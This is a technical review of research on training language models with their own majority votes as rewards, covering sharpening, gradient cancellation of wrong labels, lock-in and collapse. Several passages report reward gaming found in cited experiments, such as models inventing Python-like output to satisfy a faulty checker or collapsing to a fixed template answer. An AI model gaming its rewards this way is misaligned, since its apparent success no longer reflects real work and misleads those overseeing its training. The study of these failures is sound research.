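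The rewards help explain the exceptions. In the two runs that ended well, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward sample was usually correct. In the run that ended badly, the highest-reward sample kept switching between right and wrong. Greedy decoding can miss a solution that the model scores higher as a whole. Sharpening can therefore correct a greedy answer without outside help, in line with Huang, Block and colleagues' idea of hidden knowledge.

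These runs used a reward related to entropy instead of majority votes. Each sample's reward was the average log probability that the model gave to its tokens, regardless of whether its final answer matched the others. Suppose five of eight samples reach 12 through varied and hesitant reasoning, while one reaches 18 in a short, confident text. A vote would reward the five that reach 12, but the entropy reward would be highest for the one that reaches 18. He and colleagues treat both rewards as forms of sharpening because both favour outputs to which the model already gives high probability. Their general argument is a proof sketch, and they say that a rigorous version would need further conditions.

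The rate of three in 25 is therefore not an estimate of how often majority-vote training changes a modal answer. It would be a rough estimate anyway, since it is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 3% and 31%. The only per-problem check that used votes was the one on four problems. Each run involved a single problem, so neither experiment could show whether training on other problems would have corrected the mistakes.

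### Whether the loop adds information

Advocates of the sharpening view accept that majority-vote training is useful. It can make one sample about as accurate as a vote of 64, which saves much computation every time someone uses the model. But they deny that the model learns anything new about which answers are correct.

This view is clearly right in one sense, since no information about the correct answers enters the loop from outside. A vote also discards information by reducing a whole set of samples to one winning answer, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows with a theorem. For example, a runner-up with 31 of 64 votes gets the same reward of 0 as an answer that appeared once by mistake.

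The data-processing inequality limits the information a model can gain from training on its own votes, but that does not prevent its accuracy from rising. A model that has learned the rules of multiplication contains, in a sense, the product of any two numbers, even if it often miscalculates. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model may have all the facts it needs and still fail because it uses them badly. Training that leads it to use better methods could raise its accuracy substantially without adding any facts. The claim that training never changes the leading answer to a question is much stronger than the limit on information, and it depends on the theorem's two assumptions and on treating questions separately.

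Training on the majority vote for one question can also correct the majority answer on another. Suppose the model answers questions A and B using either a sound method or a faulty one. On each question, the sound method always gives the right answer and the faulty method always gives the same wrong answer. The model uses the sound method in 70% of its samples on A but only 45% on B, so the majority answer on B is wrong. If training on A's vote triples the odds of using the sound method on both questions, its share rises to about 88% on A and 71% on B. The majority answer on B is then correct, although nobody supplied an answer to either question. If the model had mostly used the faulty method on A, the same process would have made that method more likely on B too.

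Wilson et al. observed changes of this kind in a full training run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which they had held out of training. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. About 4% of the initially correct majorities became wrong, fewer than resampling would cause. He et al. also found that training on some problems could correct the answers to others, and that models trained with TTRL can become more accurate than their original votes. Both findings conflict with a strict reading of their own theorem.

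Sharpening still accounts for most of the improvement in that run. On all of MATH-500, Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of majority-vote training raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 percentage points but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6. Gold-label training from the same starting point, with the same questions at every step, raised single-sample accuracy by 26.2 points, only slightly more, and vote accuracy by 9.9 points, almost four times as much.

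## The case that wrong labels cancel across questions

The sharpening theorem considers each question separately, and on a single question a wrong majority can only do harm. Wilson and colleagues argue that it is better to study the whole batch, because each update sums the contributions of many questions. If wrong labels on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions, most of their effect cancels out, while the effects of the correct labels build up. By their account, the number of wrong labels matters less than whether those labels reinforce the same mistake.

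### How gradients add up

A language model's parameters are a list of numbers, several billion long for most of the models in these experiments. A gradient is a list of the same length, in which each entry is the rate at which some quantity, such as the log probability of a sample, changes as the matching parameter increases. One can picture the gradient as an arrow, with a length and a direction, in a space with one dimension per parameter.

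To compare the directions of two arrows $u$ and $v$, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dot product $u\cdot v$ multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For example, in a model with two parameters, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. With billions of parameters, two unrelated arrows are almost always very nearly at right angles.

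Even a slight alignment between many arrows makes a large difference to their sum. If $B$ arrows each have length $s$ and their average pairwise cosine is $\rho$, then

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\right\|^2 = B s^2\,\bigl[1+(B-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The same expression in brackets appeared in the variance of correlated votes, where $\rho$ measured how much the samples had in common. If 10,000 arrows of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum is about 100 long, because it grows like a random walk. If the average cosine between pairs is only 0.02, the sum is about 1,418 long. Wilson and colleagues call errors coherent if they share a direction in this way and incoherent if they don't.

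### Shrinkage and misdirection

The vote update and the gold-label update differ only because of wrong majorities. Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into a part along the gold-label update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold-label update that is missing from the vote's update. Misdirection, $R_\perp=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, is the length of the sideways part relative to the gold-label update. With $\beta=0.1$ and $R_\perp=0.3$, an update moves the model 90% as far in the right direction as gold labels would and 30% as far sideways, which puts it about 18 degrees off course. Shrinkage mostly acts like a lower learning rate, so longer training can make up for it, but misdirection changes where the model ends up.

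Their second proposition calculates misdirection from the make-up of the batch. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions have wrong majorities. The sideways errors from those questions have typical size $s_e$ and average alignment $\rho_e$, and the gold-label contributions of all the questions have typical size $s_g$ and average alignment $\rho_g$. Using the formula for a sum on both groups and dividing one by the other gives

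$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and gold-label contributions are equally large, and $\rho_g=0.02$. With 256 questions and incoherent errors, $R_\perp^2=0.3/6.1\approx0.049$, so misdirection is about 0.22. The table shows how misdirection changes with batch size.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection with incoherent errors ($\rho_e=0$) | Misdirection with errors as aligned as the signal ($\rho_e=0.02$) |
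|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

As the batch grows, incoherent errors keep shrinking relative to the signal, but coherent errors shrink only toward a floor of $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.3 here. If the errors were ten times as aligned as the signal, the floor would be about 0.95, and the errors would move the model almost as far as the signal does.

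The argument applies Condorcet's reasoning to questions instead of samples. If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples can't correct it, because the same parameters produce them all. Training on more questions can dilute the effect of that wrong label, provided that the errors across questions have no common cause.

The proposition holds for any share of wrong labels, but it covers only the direction of the update. If every label is wrong, incoherent errors may cancel and leave nothing useful. In the extreme case of the earlier calculation for randomly flipped rewards, the expected update is zero at an error rate of 50%.

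### How closely votes agree with an answer key

To test the account, Wilson and colleagues drew 16 samples per question from five models, three Qwen and two Llama, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the gradient of every sample and compressed it to 65,536 numbers, which changed the cosines by no more than 0.004. They could then compute the update for any reward from the same samples by changing the advantages that weight the gradients.

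A cosine of 1 would be too strict a standard for a finite batch. Most of a question's gradient is peculiar to that question, and even two gold-label updates from different questions are far from parallel. The researchers therefore divided the questions into random halves, took the vote update from one half and the gold-label update from the other, and compared their agreement with that of two gold-label updates. They also estimated the cosine that an unlimited supply of questions would give:

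$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

Here $X$ is the cosine between votes and gold labels, $Y$ between gold labels and gold labels, and $Z$ between votes and votes, all across the two halves. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were 0.399, 0.438 and 0.362, so $c_\infty$ is about 1. The vote update agreed less well with gold labels on this model because it was noisier, with no sign that it pointed in a different direction on average.

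| Model | Gold labels against gold labels | Votes against gold labels | Estimate for unlimited questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

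All five cosine estimates are 1 within their margins of error. An estimate can exceed 1 by chance, though a true cosine can't. The margins differ a lot. The interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base allows an angle of up to about 9 degrees between the two updates, and the interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct allows up to about 23 degrees.

The errors that voting introduced appeared to have almost no common direction. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their average cosine with one another was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. For gold-label contributions, the average was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong.

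Less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own contribution, so a wrong label has little influence even on the question it belongs to. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions with wrong majorities, and Wilson and colleagues calculate that the vote update would still make a correct answer more likely on 82% of them. The other questions in the batch pushed the model towards the correct answer almost exactly as strongly as they would have with gold labels.

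About one in five of these questions still don't improve. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how this can happen even when every reward is correct. Because all questions share the same parameters, an update that raises the probability of success on one can lower it on another whose gradient points the opposite way. The cancellation argument applies to the batch as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee improvement on any particular question.

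The comparison favors voting in one respect, because it leaves out questions on which gold labels would produce no update, such as those where every sample is wrong. A zero update has no direction to compare. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of the 256 questions. Voting still rewards a wrong answer on many such questions, as in the first section's example, where the correct answer was 40 and no sample gave it. When Wilson and colleagues restored the excluded questions, the estimate for unlimited questions stayed close to 1 (0.985), but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote update also became longer, so the angle grew proportionally less than misdirection did, from about 22 degrees to about 28.

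Answer format may also explain some of the agreement. Before training, about a third of the samples from Qwen3-4B-Base had no answer the program could extract, and such samples get a reward of 0 whether the label comes from a vote or an answer key. Both kinds of training therefore push the model to finish with a readable answer on every question, whatever the label. In the gold-label run, the share of samples with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps. Wilson and colleagues don't separate this part of the shared direction from any improvement in mathematics.

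### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

If the account is right, the same number of errors should be harmless or ruinous depending on their pattern. Wilson and colleagues tested this on samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by reversing some of the gold-label rewards. In one version, they reversed rewards at random. In the other, they took the reward away from the longest correct samples and gave it to the shortest wrong ones, so that every question favoured shorter answers.

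| Rewards reversed (approximate) | Estimated cosine with the gold-label update, random choice | Estimated cosine, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At a 20% error rate, random errors did not change the direction of the update, while the length rule turned it by about 73 degrees. At 30%, the length rule made it point slightly backwards.

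Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong on the same samples and had a cosine of 0.997. Using the answer of one randomly chosen sample as the label got 18.9% wrong and had a cosine of 0.961, with an interval that stayed below 1. The paper attributes the shortfall to a bias towards common answers, which random choice introduces on every question, whereas a majority vote errs only where the majority is wrong.

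Shared errors don't always do this much damage. An off-the-shelf reward model, a program that scores answers by learned preferences, made errors that were more aligned than the length rule's, but its update still had a cosine of 0.982 with the gold-label update. This may be because its errors lay mostly along the gold-label update, so they changed the update's length but not its direction.

### Twenty steps of training

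Agreement at the start matters little unless it lasts as the model changes. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own votes in the 20-step run from the previous section, misdirection fell from 0.43 to 0.24. But it was 0.62 at step 10, when gold-label updates from different questions also agreed unusually poorly with one another. The researchers have no explanation for this.

The best evidence that training on some questions improves answers to others is still that the majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard held-out problems where it had been wrong. The training set contained one of the 134 test problems word for word and problems closely resembling two more, but leaving these out made little difference.

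Although updates from gold labels and from majority votes point in nearly the same direction at each step, training on gold labels produced a better model. Its 64-sample vote scored 84.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% after training on votes. Random errors in each batch's update direction are probably not the main cause of the gap, because doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly narrow it.

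Small errors could also add up from one step to the next. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold-label updates. The length of the summed errors grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594. When the researchers gave the same errors random signs, the exponent was 0.540, so the real errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

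By the formula for sums, an average cosine of 0.03 would make the shared part of the error dominate after about 33 steps, longer than the run lasted. Gold-label updates are much more aligned from step to step, so the accumulated error could stay small relative to their sum as long as the questions keep producing a strong correct signal. Nine steps are too few to show whether the error would stay small.

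The age of the labels also matters. At step 20, majority answers from the untrained model were right on 33% of the questions and those from the current model on 35%. But the old labels produced only 63% of the gold-label update, compared with 98% for the current ones, and added only a little more misdirection. Shrinkage mainly slows training, so this is compatible with Shafayat and colleagues' earlier finding that fixed labels from the starting model led to about the same final accuracy.

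The comparison of whole runs covers only one model, from the Qwen family, whose models often improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The five-model comparison is broader, but except for Qwen3-4B-Base, it covers the models only before they train on votes.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

He and colleagues had already found that training on wrong answers could help with other questions. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which the sample with the highest reward was usually wrong and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each for 100 passes. Then they tested each trained model on two other problems that the original model got wrong with greedy decoding. Both answers changed from wrong to right in these runs, although the model was becoming more confident in a wrong answer to its training problem.

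Errors can't have cancelled across questions here, because each run trained on only one question. The reward also involved no voting, since it was the entropy-related one from the 25-problem experiment. The two test problems were easy to repair, since they were the two that training had corrected in that experiment. A general rise in confidence may have been enough to bring out those answers. Still, the experiment shows that training on one problem can correct the answer to another.

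A second experiment, by He et al., did use majority votes. They drew 64 samples per question and selected 32 questions on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the samples. They trained the same model on these questions, using the majority answer among eight samples as the label. In a few early steps, one or two of the 32 labels were right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

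Cancellation can't fully explain this gain either. If nearly all the labels are wrong and their errors cancel, something else in the update must be helping. Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that wrong majorities carry something useful. On questions where the majority was wrong, the contributions from voting had an average cosine of 0.009 with one another, slightly higher than that of the gold-label contributions on the same questions. The useful part could be better reasoning, or just the habit of finishing with a readable answer. Training on the same 32 questions with random rewards would have helped distinguish these, but He and colleagues didn't do this.

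### Wrong labels over longer runs

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, put wrong labels into much longer runs and measured the final accuracy. They replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is what a wrong majority would supply. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correct labels in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models on both subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more were wrong.

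If the errors in wrong labels are mostly incoherent, models should tolerate many of them. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the differences between models to what each model learned before reinforcement learning. Llama learned wrong labels on mathematics almost as quickly as right ones, which they take as a sign that it was memorizing answers. Their result doesn't carry over directly to voting, because most of the same models did not improve when majority votes replaced all the labels.

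*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found less tolerance for similar labels, which were wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Compared with training on clean labels, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The model trained entirely on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each. The paper started from the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that about 16% of them were correct, so correct labels may have produced part of the gain in that earlier experiment.

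Both sets of results show small losses when few labels are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* classes a model's own wrong answers as errors that lower accuracy gradually, because they are tied to particular questions and the model can't produce them at will to earn rewards. It warns most strongly about errors that the model can learn to trigger on any question.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors of that kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, with fresh questions at every step, and deliberately introduced faults into the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training. But when the program also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and invent its output instead of calculating. One model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with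 85.6% when the rewards were correct.

In another version, the program accepted wrong answers close to the true sum. Accuracy rose and then levelled off below that of clean training. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum. The program made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because the rewards pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. The two-sided errors had partly cancelled out. Majority voting has no fault as simple as a magic word, but the experiment shows over a whole training run that fewer errors can do more harm if they all push the model in the same direction.

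### Shared misconceptions and repeated questions

Wrong answers can look unrelated and still have a common cause. A model that applies the false rule $(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2$ calculates $(3+4)^2$ as 25 and $(2+5)^2$ as 29, when both should be 49. Rewarding either answer strengthens the same false rule, so adding more questions of this kind to a batch doesn't make the errors cancel. If the model had instead copied a digit wrongly in one problem and misread a word in the other, the two errors would have little in common.

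Wilson and colleagues therefore expect answer keys to have the greatest advantage over voting in subjects where misconceptions are widespread. They didn't test such a subject. Their training questions were varied mathematics problems, on which incoherent errors are more likely than on questions that all invite the same mistake.

They also expect trouble when training repeats the same questions. A question with a wrong majority usually receives the same wrong label on the second pass, so its new error points in nearly the same direction as its old one. In the earlier example, 10,000 different questions reduced misdirection to 0.04. If the program instead goes through 256 questions 40 times and their gradients barely change between passes, the signal and the error both grow fortyfold, and misdirection stays at 0.22. Misdirection could even rise if the samples come to agree on the correctly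 labeled questions first, because a question on which all samples agree no longer contributes to the update.

The evidence on repetition doesn't fit this prediction neatly. Training with TTRL still raised accuracy with 80 passes through the 30 AIME problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps of 32 questions each, drawn from sets of different sizes. With a set of 32, the model trained on each question 600 times, and its accuracy held steady in all three runs. With a set of 16,384, it trained on each question about once, and training on votes ended in collapse.

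He and colleagues propose that a model can memorize its answers to a few questions without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the model's outputs on its training questions had moved less than half as far from the original model's as they had with 512 questions. Agreement may also have limited the change with 32 questions, because the samples for almost every question soon agreed on one answer, leaving little for later updates to reinforce. Errors on repeated questions can therefore accumulate without spreading to other questions, and the formula for misdirection doesn't account for this.

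## Whether training locks in wrong answers

Lock-in occurs when a wrong answer to one question keeps winning the majority vote despite further training. The model can still improve on other questions. In collapse, by contrast, accuracy falls generally during training while the samples agree more and more. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every question. People often confuse lock-in with collapse because both end in confident errors.

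Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. If training locks in the first majority answer to every question, the samples on each question come to agree and the model stays right on 60. If the model instead collapses and answers 1 to everything, it is right only on the few questions whose answer is 1. Reward accuracy distinguishes these outcomes. When all the samples on a question agree, each gets a reward of 1, which is correct only if the majority label is correct. Reward accuracy then equals label accuracy, so it is 60% after complete lock-in and close to zero after collapse.

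### Why the same answer to everything earns the maximum reward

With a large vote, the expected reward on a question is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Averaged over questions, the quantity that training tries to maximize is

$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a\, p(a\mid x)\right]$$

where $p(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the final answer $a$ to question $x$. The highest possible value is 1, and a model reaches it whenever it never varies its answer to a given question. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, and nothing in it requires different questions to have different answers. A model that solves every problem therefore earns the maximum, and so does one that ends every text with "the answer is 1". With gold labels, the second model would earn a reward only on the few questions whose answer is 1. Shafayat and colleagues make this argument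 and expect training to end in such a state when reaching it is easier than learning to solve the problems.

Hard questions can make it easy for training to lock in a wrong answer. Suppose a model can't solve many of its training problems. On each of these, it guesses 1 in 20% of its samples and scatters the rest over a hundred different answers, so 1 wins nearly every vote. Samples that end in 1 then get an advantage of +0.8 and all the others get −0.2, so the updates strengthen the same habit on one problem after another. These are coherent errors, which don't cancel in a large batch. Easy questions weaken the habit, because the correct answer outvotes the guess and the update penalizes guessing.

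Once the model answers 1 to everything, all the samples agree, every advantage is zero, and the votes provide nothing to pull it back.

### Collapse in long runs

Shafayat and colleagues saw training end this way when they ran SRT on DAPO, the set of 17,398 problems on which their method came closest to failing outright. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on held-out competition problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while gold-label training on the same problems kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward the model earned from its own votes jumped, and so did the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outputs and those of the starting model. The researchers read the outputs and found essentially random tokens followed by a "template" final answer that hardly depended on the question.

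SRT uses 16 problems per step, so one pass through DAPO takes 1,087 steps. Performance peaked roughly halfway through the first pass, before the model had seen any problem twice, so collapse doesn't require repeated problems. On the easier MATH collection, collapse occurred only when training continued beyond two passes.

Three other results from these experiments bear on the cause of the collapse. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, which is expected if the whole model was changing. Training stayed stable when the starting model set the labels in advance, which keeps a template answer from winning votes. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also avoided the collapse, even over three passes, whether the researchers picked the problems with an answer key or by the size of the majority. That fits the idea that a shared guess spreads through questions the model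 can't solve. Fixed labels don't fully protect against collapse, though. In the experiment by He and colleagues where accuracy fell to zero, the rewards were also fixed, but the program kept reusing the same old samples.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, and at first training on majority votes matched or beat training on gold labels on three competition tests. Then the reward from the votes kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples per question, the number of questions per parameter update and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly all settings ended in decline, differing mainly in how long it took. A run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through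 the training data.

The researchers conclude that the rise and fall may be a fundamental limit of rewards that come from the model itself. They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text, and three of these failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers very short, because each added token lowers that probability. Rewards based on average entropy led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty, which rewards token probabilities that are far from uniform, degraded gradually, as majority voting did. Majority voting may take longer to degrade because it depends only on the final answer.

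### Few questions, little collapse

The number of different training questions mattered more than any of these settings. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues on DAPO sets of different sizes, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, including in all three runs with 512.

Over 600 steps, the model sees each problem 150 times in a set of 128 and about 38 times in a set of 512, so training was more stable on the set with more repetition. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off but did not fall. They attribute this to the samples agreeing early, after which training practically stops. In a large set, there are still problems on which the samples disagree, and training on these rewards the model for becoming more consistent in whatever way is easiest.

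On this explanation, lock-in protects a model from collapse, because once every question has a settled answer, right or wrong, the votes have nothing left to reinforce. For example, when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen for their wrong majorities, lock-in was complete and accuracy on other tests still rose. The same reasoning favours training directly on a small test, as TTRL does. He and colleagues compared training on 40 AMC problems with training on DAPO, using 40 problems per step in both cases. Accuracy rose at first in both, but it later fell with DAPO and stayed up with the AMC problems, which also improved the model's results on AIME 2024.

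### Differences between model families

How soon a model collapses also depends on what it learned before. He and colleagues trained four models on DAPO with majority votes and followed their reward accuracy:

- Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, fell to nearly zero by step 200.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model of the same size with earlier training in written reasoning, stayed above 80% throughout.
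- Llama-3.1-8B, also a base model, failed by step 40.
- Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version with additional training on example answers, improved at first and collapsed later.

By the formula given earlier, $R = L + (1-L)(1-\bar s-\bar c)$, reward accuracy can be near zero only if almost no labels are right and almost no samples give a wrong answer other than the label. Lock-in alone can't produce this unless nearly every majority was wrong to begin with, because questions with right majorities would keep their right labels. In these runs, some majorities that were right must also have become wrong.

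He et al. measure how well a model is suited to reinforcement learning by the training step at which its reward accuracy drops below 1%. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families under settings that speed up collapse, with eight samples per question and one question per parameter update. The models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps, and those that took longer tended to gain more from gold-label training. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model's ability before training determines how long it can safely learn from its own votes.

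### Falling label accuracy in R-Zero

A system that writes its own questions never has to repeat one, but its label accuracy can fall for a different reason. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The first, called the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the second, called the Solver, answers them. If a share $\hat p$ of the Solver's answers to a problem match its majority answer, the Challenger's reward is

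$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

less a penalty for writing similar problems. The reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree. The program then collects 10 answers to each of 8,000 new problems, keeps the problems on which between three and seven match the majority, and trains the Solver on those majority answers for 15 steps. After that the next round begins.

The researchers checked 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. The table shows the accuracy of the majority labels and of two versions of the Solver on each set.

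| Problems from | Label accuracy | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79% | 59% | 61% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 53% | 53.5% |
| Round 3 | 63% | 47% | 50.5% |

Label accuracy fell by 16 points, but harder problems can explain most of the fall. The round 1 Solver, unchanged, scored 12 points lower on the third set of problems than on the first. On the round 1 problems, the round 3 Solver was slightly more accurate than the round 1 Solver. These figures are therefore no evidence that wrong answers were locking in.

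The Solver did eventually decline. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on mathematics tests rose for three rounds, to 49.1, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. By then only 42% of the labels were right, according to Gemini's judgments on a separate set of problems. But this model's best round had a label accuracy of only 49%, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after a first round with 71%. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline, and suggest that the models lose variety or amplify their own biases. When one model played both roles, its labels were less accurate in every round and its test scores fell from the second round on.

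### Tracking individual problems

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed every problem through TTRL training, using three models and four mathematics tests. They found that 21.6% of problems "degraded" and only 0.7% were "learned". They argue that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model already gets right, and that average scores hide the damage it does on other problems.

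The "extinction window" in the title is the early part of training, when correct answers still win votes on problems that the model will end up getting wrong. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on such problems at first, but almost none by the last third of training. Problems that had degraded rarely recovered. The share of correct samples was 41.1% while the majority answers were still changing often, and 3.3% after they settled.

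Recovery is difficult once the correct answer becomes rare. If a question's correct answer has a probability of 3.3%, it still appears at least once among 32 samples about two times in three. But it has practically no chance of winning the vote, so it receives a negative advantage whenever it appears, and the update makes it rarer. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the question contributes nothing to the update, and only training on other questions could bring the correct answer back.

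The 21.6% figure combines three models and two tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, but results vary widely between models. The next table lists the shares of degraded and learned problems, and pass@1 before and after training.

| Model and test | Degraded | Learned | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 12.0% | 1.2% | 20.6 → 31.3 |
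| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 1.2% | 0.0% | 43.6 → 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9 → 89.1 |

Across three models and 530 problems, about 343 of the 1,590 model-problem pairs degraded (21.6%). Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of these, nearly four in five. Without that run, the degraded share would be about 7%.

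### What counts as degraded or learned

Lin and colleagues sort problems into six categories by the share of samples that are correct at the start and end of training. They average this share over the first three checkpoints for the start and the last five for the end.

| Category | Correct samples at the start | Correct samples at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | 70% or more | 60% or more |
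| Degraded | 50% or more | More than 20 points lower |
| Learned | Under 15% | 50% or more |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to under 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginal stable | 15% to under 70% | Higher, or at most 15 points lower |
| Always wrong | Under 15% | Under 50% |

None of these definitions uses the majority answer. A problem that falls from 95% correct to 55% counts as degraded, although the majority is right throughout. A problem that rises from 30% to 90% counts as "marginal stable", even if a wrong answer won the initial vote. One that rises from 10% to 45% counts as "always wrong", though 45% can be enough to win when the other answers are scattered. The ratio of 31 to 1 therefore compares falls of more than 20 points with rises of more than 35 points from near zero, and doesn't measure how many majorities changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The categories also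 overlap, since a fall from 95% to 65% fits both of the first two.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, however, the loose definition matters little. Its degraded problems lost 63 percentage points on average. Even if all of them had started at 100%, they would have ended at 37% on average, so a large share must have lost their correct majorities. The fall in correct votes from 58% to almost none also suggests this.

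Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the model's test score. A fall of 63 points on 53.8% of the problems should lower average accuracy by about 34 points, and no other category improved enough to offset that. Yet pass@1 rose by eight points. Both results could be right if they come from different stages of the run or different ways of sampling, but Lin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, the 53.8% figure is weak evidence that a rising average can conceal damage to half of the problems.

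If the damage is real, it looks more like collapse than hundreds of separate lock-ins. By definition, the correct answer to a degraded problem appears in at least half of the samples at the start. If it appears in 70%, a vote of 64 samples would return a wrong label less than once in a thousand times, even if all the wrong samples agreed. Training on the problem's own label should then strengthen the correct answer, as the sharpening theorem predicts. Lin and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer wins a few majority votes by chance and then suppresses the correct one. That can happen when the two are close. If the correct answer has 50% of the samples and one rival has 40%, about a fifth of 64-sample votes go wrong. But this can't easily explain why only 2.8% of the problems on MATH-500 stayed reliably right while 53.8% degraded. It is more likely that updates from other problems damaged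 correct answers that would have kept winning their own votes.

### Comparison with the repaired majorities

Wilson and colleagues found the opposite balance in their 20-step comparison, where training repaired 13 of 66 wrong majorities and lost few right ones. However, their study and Lin and colleagues' measured different things and used very different training methods. Wilson and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 29,000 mathematics problems. The table compares both groups' runs with SRT's on DAPO.

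| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Most solved problems degraded | A fifth of wrong majorities repaired | Accuracy rose, then collapsed |
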